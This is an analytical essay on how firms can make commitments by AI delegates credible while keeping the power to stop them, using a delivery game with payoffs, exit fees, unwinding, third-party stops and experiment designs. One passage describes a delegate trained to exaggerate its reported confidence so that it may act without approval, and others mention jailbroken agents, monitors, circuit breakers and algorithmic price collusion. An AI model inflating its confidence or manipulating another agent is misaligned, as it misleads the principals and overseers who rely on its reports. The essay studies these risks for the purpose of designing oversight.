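*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) warns that strong commitments can leave people without recourse when the stakes are high. A commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand more decisions to AI. One example is the Soviet "Dead Hand", designed to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Another is from 2003, when an automated US missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

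These examples are far removed from an unpaid invoice, since the firms can reverse a mistaken payment, unlike a missile launch. Hammond and colleagues suggest designing AI systems that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. This is safe for the metalworks as long as any change needs its consent, but not if the furniture maker can renegotiate with its own delegate alone.

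### Stopping and redirecting

The cautious view and the metalworks' need for assurance conflict less than they seem to. For safety, the furniture maker must be able to make its delegate stop acting. What worries the metalworks is that the furniture maker could use this power to keep both the brackets and the money. In the delivery game, stopping the delegate has that effect only because the money is still in the furniture maker's account. What happens to the goods makes a large difference:

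| After delivery, the furniture maker | Counterpart | Principal |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the delegate pay | 3 | 3 |
| Stops the delegate and keeps the brackets | 0 | 5 |
| Stops the delegate and returns the brackets | 1 | 1 |

If stopping the delegate leaves the brackets in the warehouse, the furniture maker has in effect defected, whatever reason it gives. If stopping the delegate sends the brackets back, and the metalworks can use them as well as before, both firms end up where they would have been without a deal. The furniture maker then gets 1 instead of 3, so it won't stop the delegate unless something is really wrong.

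Let *s* be the chance of a genuine safety stop. If the metalworks gets its brackets back after a stop, its expected payoff from delivering is 3(1 − *s*) + *s* = 3 − 2*s*. This is never less than the 1 it gets from ordinary work, however likely a stop is. If a stop leaves it with nothing, the same limits apply as for any other risk of non-payment.

The furniture maker can also replace a faulty delegate without cancelling the payment. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents or people, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that whoever assigns a task should be able to switch agents partway through. They would let a system reassign failed work automatically if its effects are reversible, but want it to stop at once or call in a human if the work is critical and irreversible.

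They also suggest that a contract could name a backup agent that takes over if the first one misses a deadline. The firms could adapt this idea by naming a simple payment program as the backup and limiting it to paying the metalworks. The furniture maker could then stop its delegate for any reason without affecting who gets the money.

### Unwinding the deal on shutdown

Stopping a delegate doesn't return the brackets it ordered. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. The furniture maker could restore the delegate's memory to the day before the order, but the brackets would still be in the warehouse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a rollback as a return to an earlier checkpoint plus an action to compensate for each effect that has already occurred. Somebody has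 to prepare these actions in advance, because a delegate that has stopped can't arrange them.

Current software gives little help with undoing an agent's actions. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets developers label what a tool does. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that these labels don't directly state how to reverse an action, who may reverse it, what reversal would cost or how long it remains possible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends settling such questions before deployment, and requiring more evidence and independent review before any action that would be hard to repair.

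The furniture maker may not know what needs to be undone. If it stops the delegate just after a payment order goes out, the bank may already have made the payment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with purchases that time out. If the furniture maker assumes the payment failed and returns the brackets, the metalworks could end up with both the brackets and the money. The firms should therefore check with the bank before they undo anything.

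Returning the goods may also not restore the counterpart's position. Nobody else can use these brackets, so after a stop the metalworks would have 0 and the furniture maker 1. Returning them still removes the furniture maker's temptation to cheat, which depends on what it gives up, not on what the metalworks recovers. But the metalworks would bear the loss from every genuine stop unless the furniture maker also paid compensation of 1. A secret that the delegate has leaked cannot be returned at all.

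A party could also use unwinding to cancel a deal for free. Suppose demand for furniture collapses in April, and completing the purchase is now worth only 0.5 to the furniture maker. It would do better to invent a fault and return the brackets, which would leave it with 1. Tomašev and colleagues want contracts to include compensation for cancelled tasks, and here a cancellation charge of 0.5 would be just enough to remove the incentive to lie.

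### Paying to exit

The firms could instead let the furniture maker stop its delegate at any time and keep the brackets if it pays the metalworks a fixed fee. Nobody would then need to decide whether the stop was justified.

| Exit fee | Counterpart | Principal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

A fee of 1 is too low, because the furniture maker still does better by stopping the delegate than by letting it pay. A fee of 3 fully compensates the metalworks, but stopping the delegate then leaves the furniture maker 1 worse off than letting the delegate pay. The furniture maker would therefore stop a delegate that may be malfunctioning only if it expected the delegate to do more than €10,000 of damage.

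At a fee of 2, the furniture maker ends up with 3 either way, so it gains nothing from a false alarm and loses nothing by acting on a real one. The metalworks gets less than the agreed price but more than it would have earned from ordinary work. In practice, the firms would have to guess the right fee, because the metalworks doesn't know exactly what the furniture maker would gain by not paying.

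The fee also has to be in a deposit that the furniture maker can't withdraw. Otherwise, the furniture maker could stop the delegate and then refuse to pay. This locks up a sum of money under a simple rule, but the furniture maker keeps full control of the delegate.

### A stop held by a third party

Another option is to let someone independent decide when a stop can cancel a deal. Chan and colleagues suggest that two users could agree in advance to reverse a transaction if an objective third party finds that one agent has "jailbroken" the other (manipulated it into breaking its own rules). An interviewee in Hu and colleagues' study similarly wanted human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions.

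If only the third party can stop the delegate, it may do so too late. It would be safer to let the furniture maker freeze both the delegate and the money immediately, and let the third party decide where the money goes. Tomašev and colleagues include similar steps in their plans for security incidents, such as cancelling a malicious agent's credentials and freezing its smart contracts. With this arrangement, the furniture maker can delay the payment by raising a false alarm, but it can't keep the money unless the third party believes the alarm.

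Suppose the third party believes one false alarm in five, and returns the money while the furniture maker keeps the brackets. A dishonest furniture maker would always raise a false alarm, since it gains 2 if it is believed and loses nothing otherwise. Tomašev and colleagues propose that anyone who disputes a completed task should have to post a bond. If the furniture maker loses a bond *b* whenever the third party rejects its claim, a false alarm gains it 0.4 on average but loses it 0.8*b*, so *b* must be at least 0.5 to make false alarms unprofitable. However, an honest furniture maker also risks losing the bond, because the third party may not recognise a real fault.

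The third party shouldn't rely on the delegate's own account of how well it is working. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that may act alone only if they report enough confidence. If training rewards an agent both for accurate reports and for acting alone, it learns to exaggerate. Suppose a delegate must report 90 per cent confidence that a shipment is sound before it can pay without approval, but its true confidence is 70 per cent. Under a common scoring rule that penalises the square of the error, exaggerating lowers its expected score by 0.2², or 0.04. It will exaggerate whenever the reward for acting alone exceeds 0.04. Lovén and colleagues suggest separating the roles as one solution, which supports giving the decision to someone other than the delegate.

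Like an escrow company, the third party might take a bribe. It would also have to understand the delegate well enough to recognise a real fault.

### Revocation for future deals only

The furniture maker could also keep the right to immediately stop its delegate from taking on new business, while every deal the delegate has already made stays in force. The rules on apparent authority work similarly.

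The arrangement is safer if the delegate keeps only the powers it needs to complete those deals. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that in high-stakes work an agent have access only for the duration of its task, and that an agent delegating part of a task pass on only the permissions that part requires. They also propose automatic "circuit breakers", which cancel an agent's permissions when its reputation suddenly drops or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour. In the delivery game, a circuit breaker would have to leave the permission to pay the metalworks in place or transfer it to a backup. Otherwise, the furniture maker could avoid paying by triggering a false alarm.

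The furniture maker remains exposed to bad deals that the delegate made before the revocation. It can limit the damage by capping the total value of the delegate's unperformed promises at, say, €200,000. The cap would also help if dishonest suppliers learned that the delegate was easy to fool and rushed to sign contracts before the furniture maker noticed. A supplier that manipulated the delegate should not be able to keep its deal, but somebody would again have to decide whether manipulation had occurred.

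A backup payment program can't take over if the furniture maker promised that the delegate itself would use its judgement, for example in handling confidential drawings. Safety and commitment conflict in these cases, because if the delegate proves unsafe, the furniture maker must either let it continue or break the promise.

### Who bears the loss of a justified stop

When the furniture maker stops a faulty delegate for good reason, nobody has cheated, but somebody may still lose money. The designs divide the loss differently:

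| Design | Counterpart after a justified stop | Principal after a justified stop |
|---|---|---|
| Unwinding, with goods the counterpart can reuse | 1 | 1 |
| Unwinding, with custom goods and no compensation | 0 | 1 |
| Exit fee of 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Third party | Depends on the decision | Depends on the decision |
| Revocation for future deals only | 3 | 3, less any damage from old deals |

Under ordinary contract law, the furniture maker would still owe the price. A good argument for this result is that the furniture maker chose the delegate and is in the best position to supervise it. Chan and colleagues warn that easy reversals could give users less reason to monitor their agents and developers less reason to build in effective oversight. They suggest insurance with premiums and deductibles, so that users would still pay part of the cost. Frequent reversals also hurt merchants, who can't predict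 demand if cancellation rates vary widely.

The argument is weaker when someone other than the furniture maker caused the stop. If the metalworks manipulated the delegate, the metalworks should bear the loss. If the developer suspends a rented model for safety reasons, the furniture maker may owe an exit fee for a decision it didn't make, and would want its contract with the developer to cover the fee.

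For most orders, the average loss is small. If 2 per cent of custom orders end in a justified stop that leaves the metalworks with nothing, it loses an average of 0.06 (€600) per order, which it could add to its price. On the thin-margin deal, the average loss is only 0.025, but that is a tenth of the 0.25 the metalworks gains from the trade.

Neither a higher price nor an exit fee helps people outside the deal. The member who lost a place on the waiting list had no connection with the agent or its user. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that such people need a way to challenge what an agent has done, and that this process should identify the action, name who will review the complaint and state the available remedies.

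## How long a lock must last, and whether counterparts respond to it

A furniture maker that can still revoke its delegate may find suppliers anyway, because the metalworks only needs a good enough chance of payment. The more chances the furniture maker will have to revoke the delegate before the money is due, the more firmly it has to lock it. The lock also has to change what the metalworks does, or the furniture maker gives up its freedom to revoke for nothing. Theory largely settles how much revocability a deal can bear, but there is much less evidence on how counterparts respond to revocability.

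### Chances to revoke before payment

Suppose that chances to revoke arise at random, at an average rate of *λ* per day, and that the furniture maker revokes at the first one. A chance might be a software update, or a day when a manager goes through the unpaid invoices. If payment falls due after *t* days, the probability that no chance arises before then is e^(−*λt*). The metalworks delivers if 3e^(−*λt*) is at least 1, so *λt*, the average number of chances to revoke before payment is due, can be at most ln 3, or about 1.1.

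On the thin-margin deal, where the chance of payment must be at least 4/5, the limit is ln 1.25, or about 0.22.

| Average gap between chances to revoke | Longest wait for payment, original deal | Longest wait, thin-margin deal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 day | 26 hours | 5 hours |
| 30 days | 33 days | 7 days |
| 73 days (five a year) | 80 days | 16 days |

The bracket order has a thirty-day payment term, so the metalworks would ship if chances came at least 27 days apart on average. On the thin-margin deal, they would have to average at least 134 days apart. A complete lock has to last until payment, and TEE_HEE's seven-day lock would have covered less than a quarter of the thirty-day term.

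The time *t* starts when the metalworks last checks the delegate, which may be well before the lorry leaves. If the last check was in mid-February, the delegate could change at any time in the two months before 15 April. Another check on the day of shipping would halve that period.

If the dates for changing a delegate are published in advance, firms can fit a deal between those dates. Suppose the furniture maker can change its delegate only on the first day of each quarter. It will certainly have a chance on 1 April, before it has to pay for brackets delivered in March. But the firms can move the delivery to 2 April and the payment to 2 May, so that the furniture maker has no chance to change its delegate in between. If chances came at random instead, at the same average rate, a thirty-day deal would escape revocation only about 72 per cent of the time.

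The metalworks can also accept more chances if some furniture makers would never use them. If one in five is honest, and the metalworks can't tell which, *λt* can rise to about 1.8.

Keeping *λ* low is hard with software because a new instruction doesn't have to wait for an update. A low rate is therefore believable only if something outside the furniture maker's control limits its access to the delegate and the money, or if its managers really don't look, which the metalworks can't observe.

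### How much freedom a principal would choose

Let *r* again be the chance that the furniture maker revokes the delegate before payment. If the metalworks delivers, its expected payoff is 3 − 3*r* and the furniture maker's is 3 + 2*r*.

| Chance of revocation | Counterpart | Principal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 3.67 | 5.67 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 4.33 | 5.33 |
| More than 2/3 (no delivery) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

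The furniture maker does best with the highest chance of revocation that the metalworks will accept, which is 2/3. The furniture maker then expects a payoff of 4.33, while the metalworks expects 1, no more than it would earn from ordinary work. A principal that offers a lock may therefore have chosen the weakest one that still gets its counterpart to cooperate.

Going up to the limit is risky because the furniture maker doesn't know exactly what else the metalworks could do with its machines. If ordinary work were worth 1.2 instead of 1, the metalworks would refuse if the chance of revocation were above 60 per cent. With an even chance of revoking, the furniture maker expects 4. Trying for 4.33 is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the order is below one in ten.

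Competition between principals would push them towards firmer locks. Suppose two furniture makers want the same week of machine time, and the metalworks can see how firmly each has locked its delegate. If one leaves a 2/3 chance of revocation, the other can win the machine time with a slightly firmer lock and still expect almost 4.33. Each has a reason to lock more firmly than the other until both have locked their delegates completely, at which point the metalworks gets 3.

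Locking is also a cheaper way to win the order than paying more. Cutting *r*, the chance of revocation, by 0.1 costs the furniture maker 0.2 and is worth 0.3 to the metalworks, while adding 0.2 to the price can't be worth more than 0.2 to the metalworks. But moving from a 2/3 chance of revocation to none raises the two firms' total by only 0.67. If a complete lock would cost the furniture maker more than that, for instance through mistakes that nobody could stop, the firms together do better with the looser lock.

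This competition doesn't help a metalworks that can't verify the locks, because a furniture maker could win the order just by claiming to have one. If several metalworks compete for one furniture maker's order, they will accept more revocability.

### When both sides can revise

Frequent revision does less damage if each side can respond to the other's changes. In *Revision Games*, Kamada and Kandori (2020) study players who prepare their actions in advance and can change them when random opportunities arise before a fixed deadline. The players observe each other throughout, and only the actions in place at the deadline count.

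Imagine two firms whose delegates will exchange customer records at midnight. Each delegate shows the other how many records it will send, and every so often both get a chance to change their numbers. They follow a plan that sets the number for each moment. If either departs from the plan, both change their numbers to zero at the next chance and keep them there.

A delegate that cheats in the afternoon will probably gain nothing, because the other delegate will have time to respond. Shortly before midnight, the other may have no chance to respond, so cheating becomes more tempting. The plan therefore reduces the number of records as midnight approaches, so that there is less to gain from cheating.

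In an example from *Cooperation in Revision Games and Some Applications* (Kamada and Kandori, 2019), giving an amount *a* lowers the giver's payoff by *a*² and raises the receiver's by *a*. Both players do best if each gives 1/2. Under the best plan of this kind, they start at 1/2 and begin to cut the amount when the time left equals the average gap between opportunities to revise it. They expect 2/e, or about 74 per cent, of the payoff from full cooperation.

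How often the players can revise doesn't affect that figure, provided they start early enough. The amounts begin to fall ten minutes before midnight if opportunities come every ten minutes on average, and ten days before if they come every ten days. A delegate that its owner can update within minutes could therefore cooperate as well in this game as one updated every month.

This doesn't work for the bracket order because, once the lorry has left, the metalworks has no action left to revise and can't punish a furniture maker that changes its plans.

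Even a simultaneous exchange of goods might fail because of its costs. In Kamada and Kandori's example, very small gifts cost almost nothing compared with what they are worth, so the temptation to cheat shrinks faster than the benefit from cooperating. If each unit has a fixed cost and a fixed value, the temptation and the benefit shrink in proportion, and they show that plans of this kind can't support any cooperation. Steel brackets are closer to this case because each piece costs about the same.

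They also consider a case with no known deadline. Two samurai guard a village that bandits will attack once, on a night nobody can predict. Each evening, both show whether they plan to defend the gate or hide. If both defend, each gets 2, and if both hide, each gets 0. If only one defends, the defender gets −1 and the one who hides gets 3. Although the fight happens only once, each can safely plan to defend as long as the other has done so every evening. With these payoffs and no discounting, this works if the chance of an attack on any given night is at most two-thirds.

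The two delegates with customer records could use the same idea by letting a random device choose when the exchange happens. They would then have no final minutes in which to cut the amounts. A random payment date wouldn't help the metalworks, because it still couldn't respond to a revocation.

### Making a change of mind more expensive over time

*A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, by Caruana and Einav, models two players who announce what they will do and can change their announcements as often as they like before a deadline. Each change has a cost, which rises from zero at the start to more than any possible gain at the end. When each player has two actions, the game has a single equilibrium, barring coincidental ties, and it doesn't depend on who moves first as long as both players can move often enough.

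In one example, a newcomer decides whether to enter a market, and an established firm decides whether to fight. A newcomer that enters loses 10 if the established firm fights and gains 3 if it doesn't. The game runs from time 0 to 20, and changing an announcement at time *t* costs *t*.

The newcomer would pay up to 10 to escape a fight, so it would back out at any point before time 10. The established firm gains 5 from driving it out, so it would switch to fighting at any point before time 5. By time 5, entering is no longer worth the cost to a newcomer that has stayed out. The newcomer therefore stays out from the start, and the established firm never has to fight.

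In the delivery game, the furniture maker is therefore committed once it would lose more by revoking than the 2 it would gain, and the metalworks should ship only after that. Changing an AI delegate doesn't usually get harder over time in this way, since adding a line of instructions is as easy on 14 April as it was on 1 March.

The firms could make the cost rise by starting the exit fee at zero when they sign and increasing it by 0.1 a day. The metalworks could wait until the fee passed 2 before shipping. The furniture maker could still cancel cheaply in the first few days, before the metalworks had cut much steel. As with a fixed fee, the money would have to be in a deposit that the furniture maker couldn't withdraw.

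Caruana and Einav also show how a player can gain by planning to change course. Suppose Ann has an action that is better for her whatever Bob does. If she starts with it, Bob's best reply leaves her with only 1. So she starts with the other action, which gives Bob a reason to choose what she wants. She waits until Bob would lose more by switching than the 7 he could gain, then switches herself. She loses 7 by switching but still ends with 6 instead of 1. A furniture maker could similarly show the metalworks a difficult negotiator that it intends to replace. The metalworks then has to allow for revocation even when the delegate looks uncooperative.

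### Pricing algorithms that firms seldom revise

Two sellers can both gain by keeping their prices high, though each would like to undercut the other. In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, Salcedo (2016) considers firms that let software set their prices. Each firm commits to an algorithm that it can revise only occasionally, and its competitors can learn over time what the algorithm does. Salcedo concludes that, within certain ranges of the parameters, the firms' long-run joint profits are close to a monopolist's in every equilibrium.

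A two-day example shows why. Each firm makes 2 a day if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it makes 3 and the other makes nothing. One firm's algorithm charges the low price on the first day and copies the rival's first-day price on the second. The rival can read this algorithm and choose its own prices.

In Salcedo's example, if the rival charges the high price on the first day, it makes nothing that day, but it can expect the algorithm to charge the high price on the second day, when the rival can undercut it and make 3. Let *m* be the chance that the firm revises its algorithm before the second day. The rival makes at least 3 − 2*m* by raising its price first and at most 2 + 2*m* by starting low, so it raises its price if *m* is below 1/4. It does so only because the algorithm is likely to stay the same for another day.

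Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, object that Salcedo's main result holds only as revisions become vanishingly rare. The result depends on how often firms revise relative to how fast they discount future profits. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, the future would have half the weight in a firm's decision if revisions came every 20 years on average, and a tenth if they came every 180 years. If each firm instead revises five times a year, which Lamba and Zhuk consider more realistic, collusion is no longer inevitable and many outcomes are possible.

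They still expect algorithms to help firms collude. Many of the other outcomes depend on long, irregular sequences of algorithms, which they consider unrealistic. If each firm responds only to its rival's current algorithm and ignores the history, they find that some collusion is inevitable and extreme collusion is very likely. In *Efficiently breaking the folk theorem by reliably communicating long term commitments*, Levine similarly finds that the long-run outcome of a simple repeated game must be collusive if firms can reliably communicate or infer each other's algorithms.

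There is also evidence that real firms stick to their pricing software for a while. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* uses frequent price records from large online retailers to show that those with faster software quickly respond to price changes by slower rivals, which suggests commitment to an automated strategy. But firms that leave a profitable pricing rule alone might still revoke the authority of a delegate that is about to pay for goods they already have.

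Five revisions a year would be far too many for Salcedo's result to hold, but few enough for the metalworks. At that rate, the metalworks has a 66 per cent chance of being paid after a thirty-day term, about twice the chance it needs. The tolerable rate differs because the pricing firms compare the rate of revision with an interest rate and look years ahead, whereas the metalworks only cares about the month before it gets paid. If the furniture maker can change its delegate every ten minutes, neither argument helps the metalworks.

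### Experiments on bargaining through others

All these calculations assume that the metalworks notices that the delegation can be revoked and weighs this correctly. Real counterparts might ignore it because the delegate seems sincere, or might refuse to deal with any delegate that somebody else controls.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied how people use AI help when they bargain. The final sample was 243 people in 81 groups of three, who traded coloured chips over nine turns. Players had different private values for the colours, so trades could benefit both sides. The game came from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which used it to compare human players with AI systems.

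Each group played three times, with a different kind of help each time. An "advisor" suggested a move that the player could change, a "coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "delegate" made a move that the player could not veto. All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On each turn, players decided whether to use the help or act for themselves.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
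| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Players who used it for at least one offer | 72% | 62% | 65% |
| Change in the group's share of the possible gain | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |

In an earlier study, groups of people without AI help achieved 53.7 per cent of the possible gain. The improvement with the delegate looks substantial, but the evidence for it is only suggestive, because the p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 when Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons.

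The advisor's suggestions were about as good as the delegate's moves, but players often ignored or changed them. Players who asked the advisor for an offer changed it 29 per cent of the time, and about half of these changes made the trade smaller. Zhu and colleagues think players were following norms of fairness and caution, and point out that these norms may help people keep working together in longer relationships.

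The preference for the advisor suggests that principals value control even when they don't plan to cheat. Some players said they liked keeping full control, and others didn't trust AI at all. A firm might likewise refuse to lock its delegate for reasons unrelated to keeping the money, which would make its refusal weaker evidence of dishonesty than the delivery game implies.

The experiment provides no evidence on whether counterparts discount a revocable delegate. Zhu and colleagues hid the use of AI from the other players, so nobody could react to it. Accepted trades also took effect at once, so there was no promise to break. Players could stop using the delegate on the next turn, but they couldn't undo what it had already done.

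Zhu and colleagues suggest adding a "veto window", a short period in which the user can cancel the delegate's move before it takes effect. If the metalworks knew that the furniture maker had an hour to veto an order, it could wait an hour before buying steel and lose very little. But a veto over the payment in April would let the furniture maker keep both the brackets and the money.

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch found that people who program machines to act for them tend to cooperate more than people who act directly. This finding is relevant to *q*, the chance that a delegate starts out honest, but it doesn't show whether the other side would still trust the machine if its owner could reprogram it after receiving the goods.

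Economists including Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) and Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran experiments on delegated bargaining with human delegates, whose contracts a principal usually can't rewrite without the delegate's consent. The language models in CoopEval responded to their partners' earlier moves, but no principal in that experiment could overrule them.

No counterpart in these experiments had to rely on an AI delegate while knowing that its principal could revoke it mid-deal.

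### An experiment on revocation

In a direct test, participants could play the delivery game for real money, one as the principal and another as the counterpart, with payoffs of €1, €3, €0 and €5 as in the original table. Every counterpart would read the same conversation with an AI delegate that promises to pay, so differences in its manner couldn't affect the result. The researchers would independently vary whether the principal can revoke the delegate after delivery and whether the counterpart knows this.

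| | Counterpart knows the rule | Counterpart doesn't know the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Principal can revoke after delivery | Do counterparts deliver less often? | How often do principals cheat when nobody expects it? |
| Principal can't revoke | Does a visible lock bring more deliveries? | Does a hidden lock make any difference? |

Counterparts who don't know the rule have the same information whether or not the delegate is locked, so they should deliver equally often in both cases. Katz's result on hidden contracts likewise implies that a secret lock can't help the furniture maker. The important comparison is between the two groups that know the rule. With about 93 counterparts in each group, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in deliveries from 70 to 50 per cent.

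In a further set of trials, experimenters could tell counterparts the exact chance that the principal will get an opportunity to revoke, say 0, 1/3, 1/2 or 3/4. Counterparts who care only about average earnings and expect principals to revoke at every opportunity should deliver at chances up to 1/2 and refuse at 3/4. Many will probably refuse at lower chances because they dislike risk, or deliver even at 3/4 because they expect some principals to be honest.

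Researchers could separate these reasons by giving another group the same odds from a computer that cancels payments at random. If people accept a one-half risk from the computer but not from a principal, they mind being cheated more than being unlucky. Principals would then need firmer locks than the 2/3 threshold suggests.

The researchers should also replace the delegate with a plain program that carries out the principal's latest instruction. If counterparts trust the delegate more than the program even though the principal can revoke either at any time, they are trusting it more than they should because it seems honest. A dishonest firm could then profit from using a sincere delegate, at least until suppliers learned from experience. Repeating the game with new partners would show how quickly suppliers learn.

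The same trials should also include current language models as counterparts, since firms may leave such decisions to their own delegates. Models can be sensitive to wording, so the researchers would have to describe the power to revoke in several ways. One version could mention it prominently and another could mention it only deep in a long contract, where a supplier's delegate would be more likely to encounter it in practice.
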